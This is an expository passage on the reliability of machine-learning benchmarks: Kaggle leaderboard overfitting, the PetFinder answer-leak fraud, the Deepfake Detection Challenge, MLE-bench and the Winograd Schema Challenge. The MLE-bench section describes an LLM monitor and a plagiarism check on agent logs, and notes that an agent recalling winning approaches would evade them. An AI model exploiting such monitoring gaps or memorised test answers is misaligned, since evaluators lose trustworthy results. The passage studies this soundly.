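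The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. With 4,000 labels and 800 submissions, Blum and Hardt's inequality ensures only that, with 95% probability, the displayed score is within about 22 points of the truth, even for the best choice of η. That margin is wider than the ten points the attack gains. The simulations are better evidence that the rule helps. In them, Blum and Hardt tested a version that sets its own step to about one standard error of the difference between the new entry and the old best. They adapted the attack to this version by keeping only the lists that lowered the displayed error. Very few lists do, since only about seven in a random sequence of 800 beat everything before them. The remaining inflation was no larger than the luckiest random list would show by chance, which is about 2.5 points for 800 lists.

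A leaderboard that withholds most scores might annoy honest competitors or rank them wrongly. To check, Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to recompute the rankings in the photograph contest, which had 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. Only a few of the top ten entries changed places, and the changes were not statistically significant.

The rule also depends on each team having one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Baidu's thirty accounts on the ImageNet server would have been a problem for the Ladder too.

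### How much overfitting there was

Kaggle's records are unusually good for testing whether ordinary competitors overfit this badly. Each submission has a public score, which the team could see and react to, and a private score, which it could not. If the test data were split at random between the two, public scores that are consistently better than private ones suggest adaptive overfitting.

Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely at the 34 that used plain accuracy, the largest of which had 35,247 submissions. They plotted every submission's private accuracy against its public accuracy. If teams were mostly fitting noise, the public scores would keep improving while the private scores stayed flat. In all but one of the 34, the two rose together.

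They then looked only at the top 10% of submissions by public score, where overfitting should be worst. In one of the four largest contests, on predicting insurance purchases, public scores were about one percentage point too high. In another, on speech recognition, private scores were slightly higher than public ones.

Finally, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) calculated how often a random division of the test set would produce gaps as large as those observed. Large gaps were more common than this calculation predicted, especially among the top submissions. One of the paper's anonymous NeurIPS reviewers therefore suggested a more precise conclusion, that there is strong evidence that overfitting exists and that it is mild. This describes the results better than the statement in the paper's conclusion that there were "little to no signs" of overfitting. However,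 the calculation treats submissions as unrelated, when many of them came from similar programs and chance would affect their scores in similar ways.

Averaged over all submissions, the gap was within two points either way in most of the 34 competitions. The five with a larger gap all had something unusual about their test data:

- In a contest on recognising floor surfaces from a robot's sensors, the organisers had not divided the public and private parts at random.
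- A contest on brain recordings had about 4,000 test examples, but they came from only seven people.
- One contest had only 90 public test examples.
- Two had very small private test sets, of 209 and 100 examples.

Based on these results, Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum, but say a reliable recommendation would need a broader investigation.

Another reviewer objected that the study had excluded some of the most realistic cases. A sponsor who wants to read the brain signals of new patients, for example, should split the data by person, so that nobody in the test set appears in the training data. In the reviewer's experience, repeated testing is especially harmful when the public and private data are similar but not identical. The study cannot rule this out, because its method works only when both are random samples of the same data. Its reassuring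 result applies to large, randomly split test sets.

### Why practice was milder than the worst case

The attack uses every score as a clue about the hidden labels, but most competitors only want to know whether their latest idea beat their previous best. Blum and Hardt point out that someone who uses the leaderboard only for this is in effect applying the Ladder voluntarily. Competitors also have a reason to do so, because a false gain on the public leaderboard wins no prize, and a team that chases one may choose the wrong final entries.

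Many entries are similar, which also limits the damage, as it probably did with Baidu's 200 versions. In the photograph contest, the top 50 entries tended to fail on the same examples.

Many of the test sets were also very large. The contest with 35,247 submissions had 249,344 public examples, so the attack with 800 random lists would gain only about 1.3 points there. The meta-analysis does not separate these explanations, so it is hard to tell how much protection would remain if, for example, competitors started using automated programs to exploit the scores.

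### Leaked answers: PetFinder

A private leaderboard can't prevent cheating by a team that already has the answers. In the PetFinder.my contest, a team called BestPetting won the first prize of $10,000 with a score of 0.912, where 1 is perfect. Benjamin Minixhofer, an Austrian who had come sixth while still at school, volunteered to help the company use the winning programs. While doing so, he found that BestPetting had obtained the test answers, probably by copying public listings, and had hidden them in coded form under several layers of ordinary-looking functions.

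Kaggle disqualified the team in January 2020, about nine months after the contest closed. Minixhofer calculated that without the stolen answers the program would have scored about 0.43 and come roughly hundredth. Vice also reports that the team used a stolen answer for only one pet in ten to avoid suspicion. These figures are hard to reconcile, because correct answers for a tenth of the pets would normally raise a score by much less than Minixhofer's estimate implies. The finding that the team cheated does not depend on them, since the code contained the answers and one member, Pavel Pleskov, apologised publicly. Kaggle banned him permanently, and he lost his job at a software company that advertised that it employed top-ranked Kaggle competitors.

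The contest's statistical safeguards worked as designed, but the wrong team won because it had answers to both parts of the test, which made both its scores high. Minixhofer found the fraud by reading the code, and wanted Kaggle to require all winners to publish their code. The existing rules required winners to license their code as open source, but not to publish anything.

The platform itself can also leak answers. In a statement published in Security Report's *Kaggle fixes vulnerability that disclosed private leaderboard data via API* (2020), Kaggle admitted that a software bug may have exposed private leaderboard data since November 2019. It had identified one person it believed had used the bug to gain an advantage, and it expected most past results to stand.

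### A different kind of video: the Deepfake Detection Challenge

The Deepfake Detection Challenge shows a problem that can arise without cheating. In this contest, a deepfake was a video in which a program had replaced one person's face with another's. Facebook and several partners offered a million dollars for programs that could detect such videos, and 2,114 teams took part between December 2019 and March 2020.

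Facebook made the training data by filming paid actors and using several methods to swap their faces. The training set had 119,154 ten-second clips. The public test set had another 4,000, half of them fake, and showed people who were not in the training set. Kaggle usually divides test data at random into public and private sets, but here the organisers put together a different private set of 10,000 clips. Half came from the same project and showed new people, and the other half were real and fake videos from the internet. The organisers also added alterations that entrants had not seen, such as a filter that places a dog's nose and ears on a face. *Video Face Manipulation Detection Through Ensemble of CNNs* (2020), by one of the competing teams, says that entrants did not know how either test set had been put together.

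Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) gives the best public score as 82.56% and the best private score as 65.18%. These scores came from different programs, so the 17-point difference does not show how far any one program's score fell. The winner, Selim Seferbekov, had the best private score but had ranked fourth on the public leaderboard. The next four winners had ranked 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th. It is unclear what the percentages measure, because *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* calls them accuracy, while Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Dataset* (2020) gives the same figures as average precision, which measures how well a program ranks fakes above genuine videos.

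The contest's official metric gives a clearer comparison. Each program stated a probability p that a clip was fake, and the organisers calculated the log loss,

−(1/n) · Σ [y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for a fake and 0 for a genuine clip, and the sum runs over all n clips. Lower is better, and confident mistakes cost a great deal. A program that answers 0.5 every time has a log loss of ln 2, about 0.693.

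Dolhansky and colleagues give separate results for the two halves of the private test. Seferbekov's program had a log loss of 0.198 on the project's own clips and 0.661 on the internet videos, barely better than answering 0.5 every time. The third-place program had a log loss of 0.704 on the internet videos, slightly worse than answering 0.5 every time. Because the same programs were tested on both kinds of video, the comparison is direct evidence of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it is later used on.

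The programs had still learned something useful about internet videos. Log loss penalizes overconfidence, so a program can score badly even if it ranks most fakes above most genuine clips. The best programs had an average precision of 0.753 on these videos, against about 0.5 for guessing. Dolhansky and colleagues took this as evidence that training on their clips carries over to real deepfakes, which seems fair, though they also called the problem unsolved.

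The unusual choice of private data exposed the leading programs' weakness. If the organisers had divided only their own clips at random, the public and private scores would probably have agreed closely, and the programs would have looked nearly finished. Even so, according to VentureBeat, Facebook's chief technology officer told reporters that the winning models had 82% accuracy, so the better-known figure came from the easier test.

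The private test still left some doubts. The top two log losses were 0.4279 and 0.4284, and *Assessment Framework for Deepfake Detection in Real-world Situations* (2023) argues that the top five were so close that removing a few fake clips could have changed their order. The test also had an unrealistic proportion of fakes. Dolhansky and colleagues say that fewer than one video in a million may be a deepfake in ordinary internet traffic. If a detector caught 90% of fakes and wrongly flagged 1% of genuine videos, about 99% of the videos it flagged on the contest's balanced test would be fakes. Among a million genuine videos and one fake, the same detector would raise about 10,000 false alarms and catch at most one deepfake.

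Later organisers have added further checks. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes a contest that released its public test set only 24 hours before the contest ended and allowed one submission on it. The organisers then ran the leading teams' code on another set that they had not released. Because the rankings on the two sets were similar, the organisers did not suspect any team of tuning its program to the public test.

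### Past competitions as a test of AI agents

In 2024 Chan and colleagues at OpenAI built MLE-bench from 75 finished Kaggle competitions to test AI agents, which are language models that can write and run programs over many steps. For each competition, an agent receives the description and data and has 24 hours, on a computer with one graphics processor, to train a model and submit its predictions. The benchmark ranks the result against the competition's original private leaderboard, as if the agent had entered at the time.

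The pass mark is a medal. Kaggle awards medals by rank, and the threshold depends on the number of teams:

| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 | Top 50 | Top 10, plus one place per 500 teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10, plus one place per 500 teams |

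The main score is the share of attempts that win any medal. Few people could score well across so many subjects. Chan and colleagues found only nine people in Kaggle's records with more than 75 medals, but those nine took years to earn them.

In the first tests, OpenAI's o1-preview did best, winning a medal in 16.9% of attempts. GPT-4o won one in 8.7%, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 7.6% and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 3.0%. All four used AIDE, a harness made for Kaggle competitions. A harness is the software around a model that sets its tools, memory and prompts. In two general-purpose harnesses, GPT-4o won medals in only 4.4% and 0.8% of attempts. Those harnesses often stopped early, sometimes within the first few minutes, while AIDE kept prompting the model to improve its score until the time ran out. An MLE-bench score therefore describes a model and its harness together. The models of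 2024 are now well behind the best, but *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) reports that the same model can still perform very differently in different harnesses.

The number of attempts matters as well. With eight attempts at each competition, o1-preview's score rose to 34.1%. Chan and colleagues estimate this from n recorded runs, of which c won a medal, as

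pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

averaged over the competitions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If an agent won a medal in 2 runs out of 16, its pass@1 for that competition is 12.5% and its pass@8 is about 77%. The calculation counts a success if any of the eight runs earned a medal, even though the agent might not know which one to submit. A human competitor had to make that choice before seeing the private scores.

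Chan and colleagues give the 16.9% a standard error of 1.1 points, which covers the variation between repeated runs on the same 75 competitions. If the competitions are a sample of machine-learning work, the standard error could be as much as √(0.169 × 0.831/75), or about 4.3 points, and more runs would not reduce it. *FML-bench* (2025) questions what the sample represents, arguing that the tasks emphasise data handling and submission formatting and may draw attention away from an understanding of machine learning.

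A finished competition also loses several of its original advantages when it is reused. Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret after a competition ends, so in those cases Chan and colleagues made new test sets, usually from 10% of the public training data. They checked that a sample submission scored about the same on the old and new sets. But the agents and the human competitors were still tested on different data, and the answers to the new test sets had been public for years.

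Many winning solutions are public too, in notebooks and discussions that a language model may have seen in training. The benchmark's rules forbid agents from looking up solutions or writing predictions from memory. Another language model checks the logs for violations, and a plagiarism detector compares the agent's code with the 50 leading notebooks. A similarity above 60% leads to disqualification. These checks can catch copied code, but they would not detect an agent that remembered which approach won and wrote its own version.

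The comparison with humans is imperfect because some conditions favored the humans and others favored the agents. Human competitors often had months, while the agents had a day. The agents also had no public leaderboard, and could check only whether their file was valid, not how it scored. However, they could use methods and software that did not exist when some of the competitions took place, so a gold medal in an old contest may partly reflect a decade of progress by other people.

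That last restriction prevents an agent from overfitting during a run, but its developers can still overfit between runs, because they see the final scores, change the agent and test it again on the same 75 competitions. To reduce this risk, Chan and colleagues supplied seven more competitions for development, but developers don't have to limit themselves to those. Some researchers recommend live competitions as a remedy for contamination, the presence of test material in a system's training data, because the private answers are new. But a live competition takes months, and its private scores are secret only until it ends.

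## The Winograd Schema Challenge, 2010 to 2016: a test with a pass mark

In 2010 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as a replacement for the Turing test. It had a pass mark, set close to human performance, whereas ImageNet's organisers and most Kaggle sponsors ranked entrants without saying what score would count as success.

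### The Turing test in practice

Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950 to end the argument about whether machines can think. He had in mind a long, unrestricted conversation by text. The Loebner Prize, a contest for conversation programs, was a well-known attempt to run a restricted version. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) reports that judges had only five minutes per conversation, and that the winning programs rarely answered a question directly and filled the time with jokes, puns and quotations, most of them prepared in advance.

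Levesque and colleagues objected that the Turing test rewards deception. If a judge asks a machine how tall it is, the machine has to invent a height or dodge the question, and neither has much to do with thinking. They also objected that the test has no clear criterion, because two people can read the same transcript and reach different verdicts. In 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old, convinced ten of thirty judges that it was human. Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz, in *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge*, attributed this to its skill at shallow conversation.

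Levesque and his co-authors wanted a test that English-speaking adults would find easy and that anyone could mark. An existing test, "recognising textual entailment", came close. In it, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. But people don't always agree about what follows. If a news report says that somebody has recovered Norway's most famous painting, most readers will infer that the painting is worth more than $1,000, although the report does not strictly imply it.

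### What makes a valid schema

Levesque modelled the challenge on an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis on language understanding: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Winograd paired this with a second sentence that replaces "feared" with "advocated".

Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen in the sentence with "feared" and the demonstrators in the sentence with "advocated". The grammar is the same in both, so readers must rely on what they know about councils, protests and reasons for refusing a permit. Levesque's own best-known example is simpler: "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" refers to the trophy. If "small" replaces "large", "it" refers to the suitcase.

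A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences of this kind. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, a history written partly by the test's designers, list six conditions for a valid one:

1. The two sentences are identical except for one or two words.
2. Both contain two noun phrases and a pronoun.
3. In their natural readings, the pronoun refers to a different noun phrase in each sentence.
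4. A program cannot find the answer just by checking which noun can go with the changed word.
5. A program cannot find the answer from how often words appear together.
6. Both sentences sound natural, and people understand them easily, ideally without noticing the ambiguity.

The fourth condition excludes "The women stopped taking the pills because they were [pregnant/carcinogenic]". Changing the word changes what "they" refers to, but pills can't be pregnant and women can't be carcinogenic, so a program could match the word to the noun and ignore the rest of the sentence.

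The fifth condition excludes "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so [fast/slow]". Either vehicle could be going fast, but "racecar" and "fast" appear together so often that a program could guess the answer from that association alone. Levesque and his co-authors fixed the schema by replacing the racecar with a delivery truck. They also recommended using people's names, since no particular word is linked more to "Joan" than to "Susan". They called a schema "Google-proof" if a program could not solve it by searching a large body of text for such associations.

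Some candidate questions failed because they were too hard for people. In "Frank was pleased when Bill said that he was the winner", Frank may be pleased because he won or because Bill did.

### One sentence from each pair

A contestant sees only one sentence from each schema, and the organisers choose which one at random. This defeats any program that relies on word order. Suppose a program always picks the noun closest before the pronoun. In the trophy schema it answers "the suitcase" both times, so it is right about "small" and wrong about "large". Each sentence has an equal chance of appearing in the test, so the program's chance of a correct answer is

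½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

The same calculation applies to any rule that ignores the changed word, such as always choosing the subject of the sentence. On 60 schemas, a program using such a rule would get 30 right on average, the same as by guessing.

The calculation doesn't cover a program that uses the changed word, as the pills and racecar examples show. The designers had to judge these cases themselves, which turned out to be difficult. Kocijan and colleagues admit that nobody had specified which texts to search when checking whether two words often appear together. Google's results also differed between users and changed over time.

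### How many questions are needed

Levesque and his co-authors thought 50 questions would be enough to rule out guessing. Kocijan and colleagues later defended a test of 100 questions against complaints that the collection was too small. They argue that 100 voters are too few for a pollster who has to tell 48% from 52%, but 100 questions are enough to tell people, who score around 95%, from the programs of 2011, which scored little better than 50%.

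The binomial formula supports them. If a system has a probability p of answering each of n questions correctly, and the questions are independent, its probability of getting exactly k right is

P(k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions from n. For a system with a true rate of 95%, adding up P(k) from k = 0 to k = 50 gives the probability that it gets 50 or fewer right out of 100. The result is about 7 × 10⁻³⁸. Kocijan and colleagues give roughly 10⁻³⁶, but the difference has no practical importance. In the other direction, a program that guesses has a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ of getting at least 90 right. Even on 50 questions, it would reach 90% only about twice in a billion attempts.

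A system with a true rate of 85%, just below the pass mark, would still get 90 or more right by luck about one time in ten. The formula also doesn't address how much of common sense the test covered. The designers wanted resolving pronouns to serve as a proxy for common sense in general, but Kocijan and colleagues concede that 100 or so schemas would hardly touch many areas of it. The test was large enough to measure how well a program resolved pronouns of this kind, which is a much narrower ability than common sense.

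### Writing the schemas

Kocijan and colleagues report that writing schemas proved much harder than Ernest Davis of New York University and his co-authors had expected. Davis wrote most of the published schemas over a month in the summer of 2010, working an hour a day and producing about three schemas an hour, almost never more. In 2012 he and his co-authors estimated that a set of about 100 would take one or two weeks of work. They saw no great difficulty in this because they were planning a single test rather than a yearly contest. They also expected that they could write large numbers of schemas in a restricted vocabulary and produce sets for particular areas of common sense.

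The conditions often conflict. Davis tried "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite [foolish/worthless]." "Them" refers to the mistakes if the word is "foolish" and to the books if it is "worthless", but "foolish mistake" is such a common phrase that the sentence breaks the fifth condition, and he found no way to fix it. English usage also restricts pronouns in ways that common sense can't override. A writer cannot say that the trophy doesn't fit "because the trophy is an awkward shape and it is too small" and expect readers to take "it" as the suitcase.

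The published collection grew from a little over 100 schemas to 150. A standard file drawn from it contains 285 individual sentences, but many researchers report only on the first 273, known as WSC273, so that they can compare their results with earlier work.

The slow pace became a practical problem in July 2014, when the speech-software company Nuance Communications agreed to sponsor a contest that might take place every year. The organisers decided to use pronoun problems from books and other existing texts in the first round, and to save their unpublished schemas for a second. One problem came from a children's story: "The donkey wished a wart on its hind leg would disappear, and it did." A program had to work out that "it" referred to the wart, not the donkey or the leg.

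Morgenstern and colleagues also valued these problems because they occur in ordinary writing and may draw on kinds of common sense that a few schema writers would not think of. But a sentence from a book has no twin with the answer reversed. Authors also tend to follow conventions about pronouns, which a program can exploit without understanding the story.

### The contest rules

Leora Morgenstern, Davis and Charles Ortiz designed and ran the contest. *Updated Winograd Schema Challenge Contest Rules* (Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz, 2016) sets out two rounds of at least 60 questions each. Only programs that got at least 90% right in the book round would go on to the schema round. The first team to score 90% in both rounds would win $25,000. The top three programs that scored over 65% in the book round could win smaller prizes of $1,000, $750 and $500.

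Each team had to bring its program on a laptop, and the organisers limited access to the internet. They counted an unanswered question as wrong. The committee would disqualify a team in line for a prize if the team did not submit a paper explaining its method within three weeks. The committee had the final say on any dispute.

The organisers therefore fixed the questions, the scoring rule, the pass mark and the judge. They set a date for the contest but no date by which a machine should succeed, and they expected to hold further contests if nobody won.

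Their accounts of the pass mark differ slightly. The contest rules set it at 90%. In their earlier plan, Morgenstern and colleagues set it at 90% or three percentage points below human agreement, whichever is higher. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, in their report on the contest, *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, give it as at least 90% and within 5% of human performance. In their own trial, people gave the intended answer 96.75% of the time on the 60 questions chosen for the first round. If 5% means five points, a program would therefore have needed 54 correct answers under the rules, 57 under the plan and 56 under the report. A score of 55 would have passed only under the rules, which could have caused a dispute over the prize, but no program in 2016 came close enough for the difference to matter.

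### The human trial

Setting a pass mark based on human performance requires measuring how well people do. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz (2016), in *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*, tested 108 book problems and 89 schemas on 21 people. They recruited the participants through email lists at New York University's computer science department, and two-thirds were not native speakers of English. No participant saw both sentences of a schema, because reading one might have affected how they understood the other.

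91% of the participants' answers matched the ones the designers intended. In a larger experiment by David Bender in 2015, 403 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers had scored 92.1%. The organisers concluded from the two results that 90% was a conservative threshold for near-human ability.

The organisers also used the trial to find faulty questions. On three of the 178 schema sentences, fewer than half of the nine people who answered gave the intended answer, and the organisers blamed the questions. For the first round they chose 60 book problems on which at least 16 of 19 people had agreed. The figure of 96.75% probably overstates human ability, because it comes from the same people answering these problems, which were chosen partly for their agreement. The organisers acknowledged that it was not a statistically sound measure.

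The trial was small and its participants were unrepresentative, but unlike ImageNet's human comparison, it took place before any program sat the test.

### The contest of July 2016

The contest took place in July 2016 at an AI conference in New York, with six systems from four teams. The book problems had between two and five possible answers, so a program that guessed would get about 44% right, not 50%. The organisers' report gives these scores out of 60:

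| Entrant | First score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Quan Liu, University of Science and Technology of China, system 2 | 29 (48%) | 35 (58%) |
| Quan Liu, system 3 | 27 (45%) | 35 (58%) |
| Quan Liu, system 1 | 28 (47%) | 29 (48%) |
| Nicos Isaak, Open University of Cyprus | 29 (48%) | no correction |
| Patrick Dhondt, independent | 27 (45%) | no correction |
| Denis Robert, independent | 19 (32%) | no correction |

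Liu's scores changed because unexpected punctuation in the organisers' input file had affected a handful of questions. Before the correction, Liu's second system and Isaak's system had tied for the best score, at 48%. The press had already covered the contest that week, in articles such as MIT Technology Review's *Tougher Turing Test Exposes Chatbots’ Stupidity* (2016). The AI Incident Database's *Incident 21*, which has the same headline, still gives 48% for the two winning entries and 45% for chance. IEEE Spectrum interviewed Ortiz a few weeks later and reported the corrected score of 58%.

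Even 58% is weak evidence of ability. A program with a 44% chance of answering each question correctly would get 35 or more right about 2% of the time, and at least one of six independent programs like this would do so about 10% of the time. Liu's systems used deep learning. According to Kocijan and colleagues, most of the other entrants had given their programs only the knowledge needed for the published examples, and these programs did no better than chance on new ones.

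One contestant complained that the contest website announced a change of format only three weeks before the deadline for submitting programs by post. He had practised on the published schemas, which are short, but the test passages came from old children's novels and often contained several ambiguous pronouns in a row. The organisers had explained their plan in a magazine, but he said that only members could read it. He also said that several would-be entrants withdrew.

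His results support his further complaint that the book round was a poor test of common sense. Of his program's 29 correct answers on a recount, 21 came from rules of grammar and continuity, such as assuming that whoever acts in one sentence also acts in the next. When he switched off all the program's common-sense rules except continuity, it got the same number right. Such rules would have been useless if each problem had been chosen at random from a pair, but the book problems did not come in pairs.

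No team qualified for the schema round, so the organisers did not hold it and awarded no prizes. Ortiz told IEEE Spectrum that he did not think anybody would pass the next contest either. The organisers offered it again for a conference in 2018, according to Commonsense Reasoning, the group that promoted the challenge, but it never took place. Nuance later withdrew its sponsorship. Language models scored above 90% on the published sentences in 2019, outside the contest.

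### Warnings and replies

Several researchers had told the organisers that a program might pass without understanding anything. Kocijan and colleagues record four of these warnings:

- In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, wrote to Davis that the test would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and leave the problem of understanding untouched. He thought Winograd's sentence was a great example, but only one type among thousands.
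- In April 2011 Ed Hovy, a language researcher, told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it.
- At a conference in 2012 Craig Boutilier pointed out that people usually solve such challenges sooner or later. He asked the authors whether a pass alone would convince them that a program was intelligent.
- At a workshop in 2015 Dan Weld argued that researchers would learn to game any narrow test without making real progress in the field.

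The designers knew about this danger. In *On Our Best Behaviour*, Levesque (2014) discussed what it means for AI when "cheap tricks" produce a good semblance of intelligent behaviour. He and his co-authors had hoped the challenge would encourage research on programs with explicit knowledge of things such as space, time and emotions. But they did not require it, and in 2012 they wrote that if statistical methods worked better, "so be it".

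Davis (2015), in *What can go wrong with the Winograd Schema Challenge*, gave the fullest defence of going ahead. He thought the worst outcome would be a useless and uninteresting program that could solve halves of schemas and nothing else. He thought this might happen if the sentences contained some hidden clue that other sentences lack, if the designers had unconscious habits of style, or if there were so few possible schemas that somebody could write a separate rule for each. He considered the first two very unlikely. He could not rule out the third, but doubted that anyone would go to so much trouble for so little. Any winner also had to publish the method, so a trick would soon be exposed.

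He thought a program was more likely to win by becoming good at resolving hard pronouns in general, which would be an important achievement whatever the method.

Ortiz and others had suggested a safeguard in 2013, which was to make programs explain their answers. Davis gave five reasons against it:

1. Judges would have to assess the explanations, and the test would lose its simple right-or-wrong scoring.
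2. People would find the test harder too. If a sack of potatoes is on top of a bag of flour, anyone can see which has to move first, but few people could say much about how they know. A program might also find it easier to fake an explanation like theirs than to get the answer right.
3. The designers would have to write guidelines and sample explanations.
4. Inspecting a program's reasoning would go against Turing's idea of judging a machine by what it can do, however it does it.
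5. If a program got the answers right and failed on the explanations, people would argue about the verdict.

He preferred to mix schema halves with an equal number of hard pronouns from ordinary texts and to set the pass mark at about 85%. A trick that worked perfectly on one kind of question and was no better than a coin toss on the other would average 75% and fail. In 2016 the organisers used both kinds of question, but in separate rounds.

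This proposal would have caught a trick specific to schemas, but Hofstadter's worry was broader. He expected programs to become good at this type of ambiguity by brute force, and such programs might do well on both kinds of question. Davis thought this was extremely unlikely. He wrote that if statistical techniques were enough to resolve pronouns, he would be ready to believe they were enough for intelligence generally. In 2022, after language models had passed the challenge, he and his co-authors wrote that Hofstadter and the other critics had been right.

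## How language models passed the Winograd test, 2018 to 2026

After the 2016 contest, researchers kept testing programs on WSC273, the 273 published Winograd sentences. In 2018 the best programs still did little better than chance, but by November 2019 one had reached 90%. The new programs used language models, which use large amounts of text to estimate how likely each word is to follow the words before it.

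Levesque and his co-authors had hoped for programs with explicit knowledge of the world. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020) describes one that answered 240 of 285 sentences correctly when a person translated each sentence into logic and supplied the background facts, but only 120 when software did both jobs. The program could reason from the facts a person gave it, but nobody had found an automatic way to supply the knowledge it needed.

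### Choosing the likelier sentence

Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, avoided that problem by turning each question into a comparison of two sentences. Their method has three steps:

1. Replace the pronoun with each candidate. In the trophy question, "it is too big" becomes "the trophy is too big" in one sentence and "the suitcase is too big" in the other.
2. Calculate how probable a language model finds each sentence.
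3. Choose the candidate that gives the more probable sentence.

A language model gives the probability of a sentence of n words as a product, with one factor for each word:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) · P(w₂ | w₁) · … · P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Comparing whole sentences this way has a drawback. One of the factors is the probability of the candidate itself, which the model calculates before it reaches the rest of the sentence, so a common noun can win just because it is common. Trinh and Le therefore also tried a partial score, which counts only the words after the candidate c, in position k:

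P(wₖ₊₁, …, wₙ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁, c)

If the model gives "is too big" a probability of 0.0006 after "because the trophy" and 0.0004 after "because the suitcase", the program answers "the trophy", however common the two nouns are. On WSC273, one of their models got 56.4% right with this partial score and 53.8% with the full one.

Trinh and Le raised the score to 61.5% by combining ten models trained on different collections of text. The best earlier result they cite was 52.8%. They then added four models trained on a new collection of web pages, chosen because they shared the most words and phrases with the test questions. This brought the score to 63.7%, or 174 correct answers out of 273. Using the test questions to choose the training text meant that the test was no longer fully independent of the system, although the pages did not supply the answers and only the last six correct answers are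 affected.

Trinh and Le also looked for the words that decided each choice. For every word after the pronoun, they divided its probability given the right candidate by its probability given the wrong one. In 97 of 133 questions, the word that distinguishes the two halves of the schema was among the two with the highest ratios. They took this as a sign of "a good grasp of commonsense knowledge". But a program relying on word association would give the same result, since it could link "crutches" with "unnecessary" because they appear together in its training text, without any knowledge of broken ankles.

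### Fine-tuning on similar sentences

The next gains came partly from larger models and partly from fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for Winograd Schema Challenge* (2019), by Vid Kocijan and others, used Google's BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. The researchers hid the pronoun and had BERT calculate the probability of each candidate in its place. They fine-tuned it on two sets of sentences resembling Winograd schemas, a small one written by students and a very large one generated automatically.

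If c₁ is the right candidate for a sentence s and c₂ the wrong one, training reduced the quantity

L = −log P(c₁ | s) + α · max(0, log P(c₂ | s) − log P(c₁ | s) + β)

The first term is small when the model gives the right candidate a high probability. The second adds a penalty, weighted by α, unless the right candidate scores higher than the wrong one by a margin β. Fine-tuning therefore taught the model to tell the two candidates apart, which general training on text does not specifically reward.

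The tuned model scored 72.5% in May 2019. OpenAI's GPT-2 had already reached 70.7% without this tuning, so the lead was only five questions. Kocijan and colleagues warn that six of the students' training examples are very similar to questions in WSC273, and that researchers should remove these examples before testing.

The largest jump came in November 2019. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WINOGRANDE*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT trained for longer on more text. It scored 83.1% after fine-tuning on the students' sentences and 90.1% after fine-tuning on about 40,000 new ones. The language model was the same both times, so the seven-point gain came from the training sentences.

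| Date | Language model | Score on WSC273 | Fine-tuning on similar sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | 14 models combined | 63.7% | None |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7% | None |
| May 2019 | BERT | 72.5% | Students' and automatic sentences |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa | 83.1% | Students' sentences |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa | 90.1% | WinoGrande |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 88.3% | None |

The figures for GPT-2 and GPT-3 come from Kocijan and colleagues. With 273 questions, the standard error of a score near 90% is about 1.8 points, so GPT-3's result is hard to distinguish from RoBERTa's.

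A score of 90.1% is 246 correct answers, the minimum needed to reach the contest's pass mark of 90%. Under the organisers' earlier plan, which also required a program to score within three percentage points of people, the same result might have failed. People scored 92.1% in Bender's experiment but 96.5% when Sakaguchi and colleagues tested them, and the second figure would have raised the pass mark to 93.5%.

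RoBERTa also passed under easier conditions than the contest's. The sentences had been public for years, and researchers could try many versions of a system on them. The GLUE benchmark, a collection of language tests, came closer to contest conditions with 145 questions based on unreleased schemas. RoBERTa scored 89.0% on these in June 2019, just below the pass mark. With so few questions, the sampling error is larger than the shortfall, so this result neither confirms nor overturns the pass.

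### Questions that word association can answer

The designers had tried to exclude questions that a program could answer from how often words appear together. In 2018 Paul Trichelair and colleagues asked human annotators to look for such questions and found 37 among the 273. In one of them, a storm brings a tree down through the roof of the speaker's house, and the speaker has to get "it" either "repaired" or "removed". A program could match "repaired" to the roof because people often write about repairing roofs and seldom about repairing trees.

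Another schema describes a man who has sold his house, bought a new one and "will be moving out of it on Thursday". When Kocijan and colleagues searched Google in 2021, they got 481,000 results for "moving out of his old house" and two for "moving out of his new house". The designers had thought mainly of links between single words and had missed longer phrases like these.

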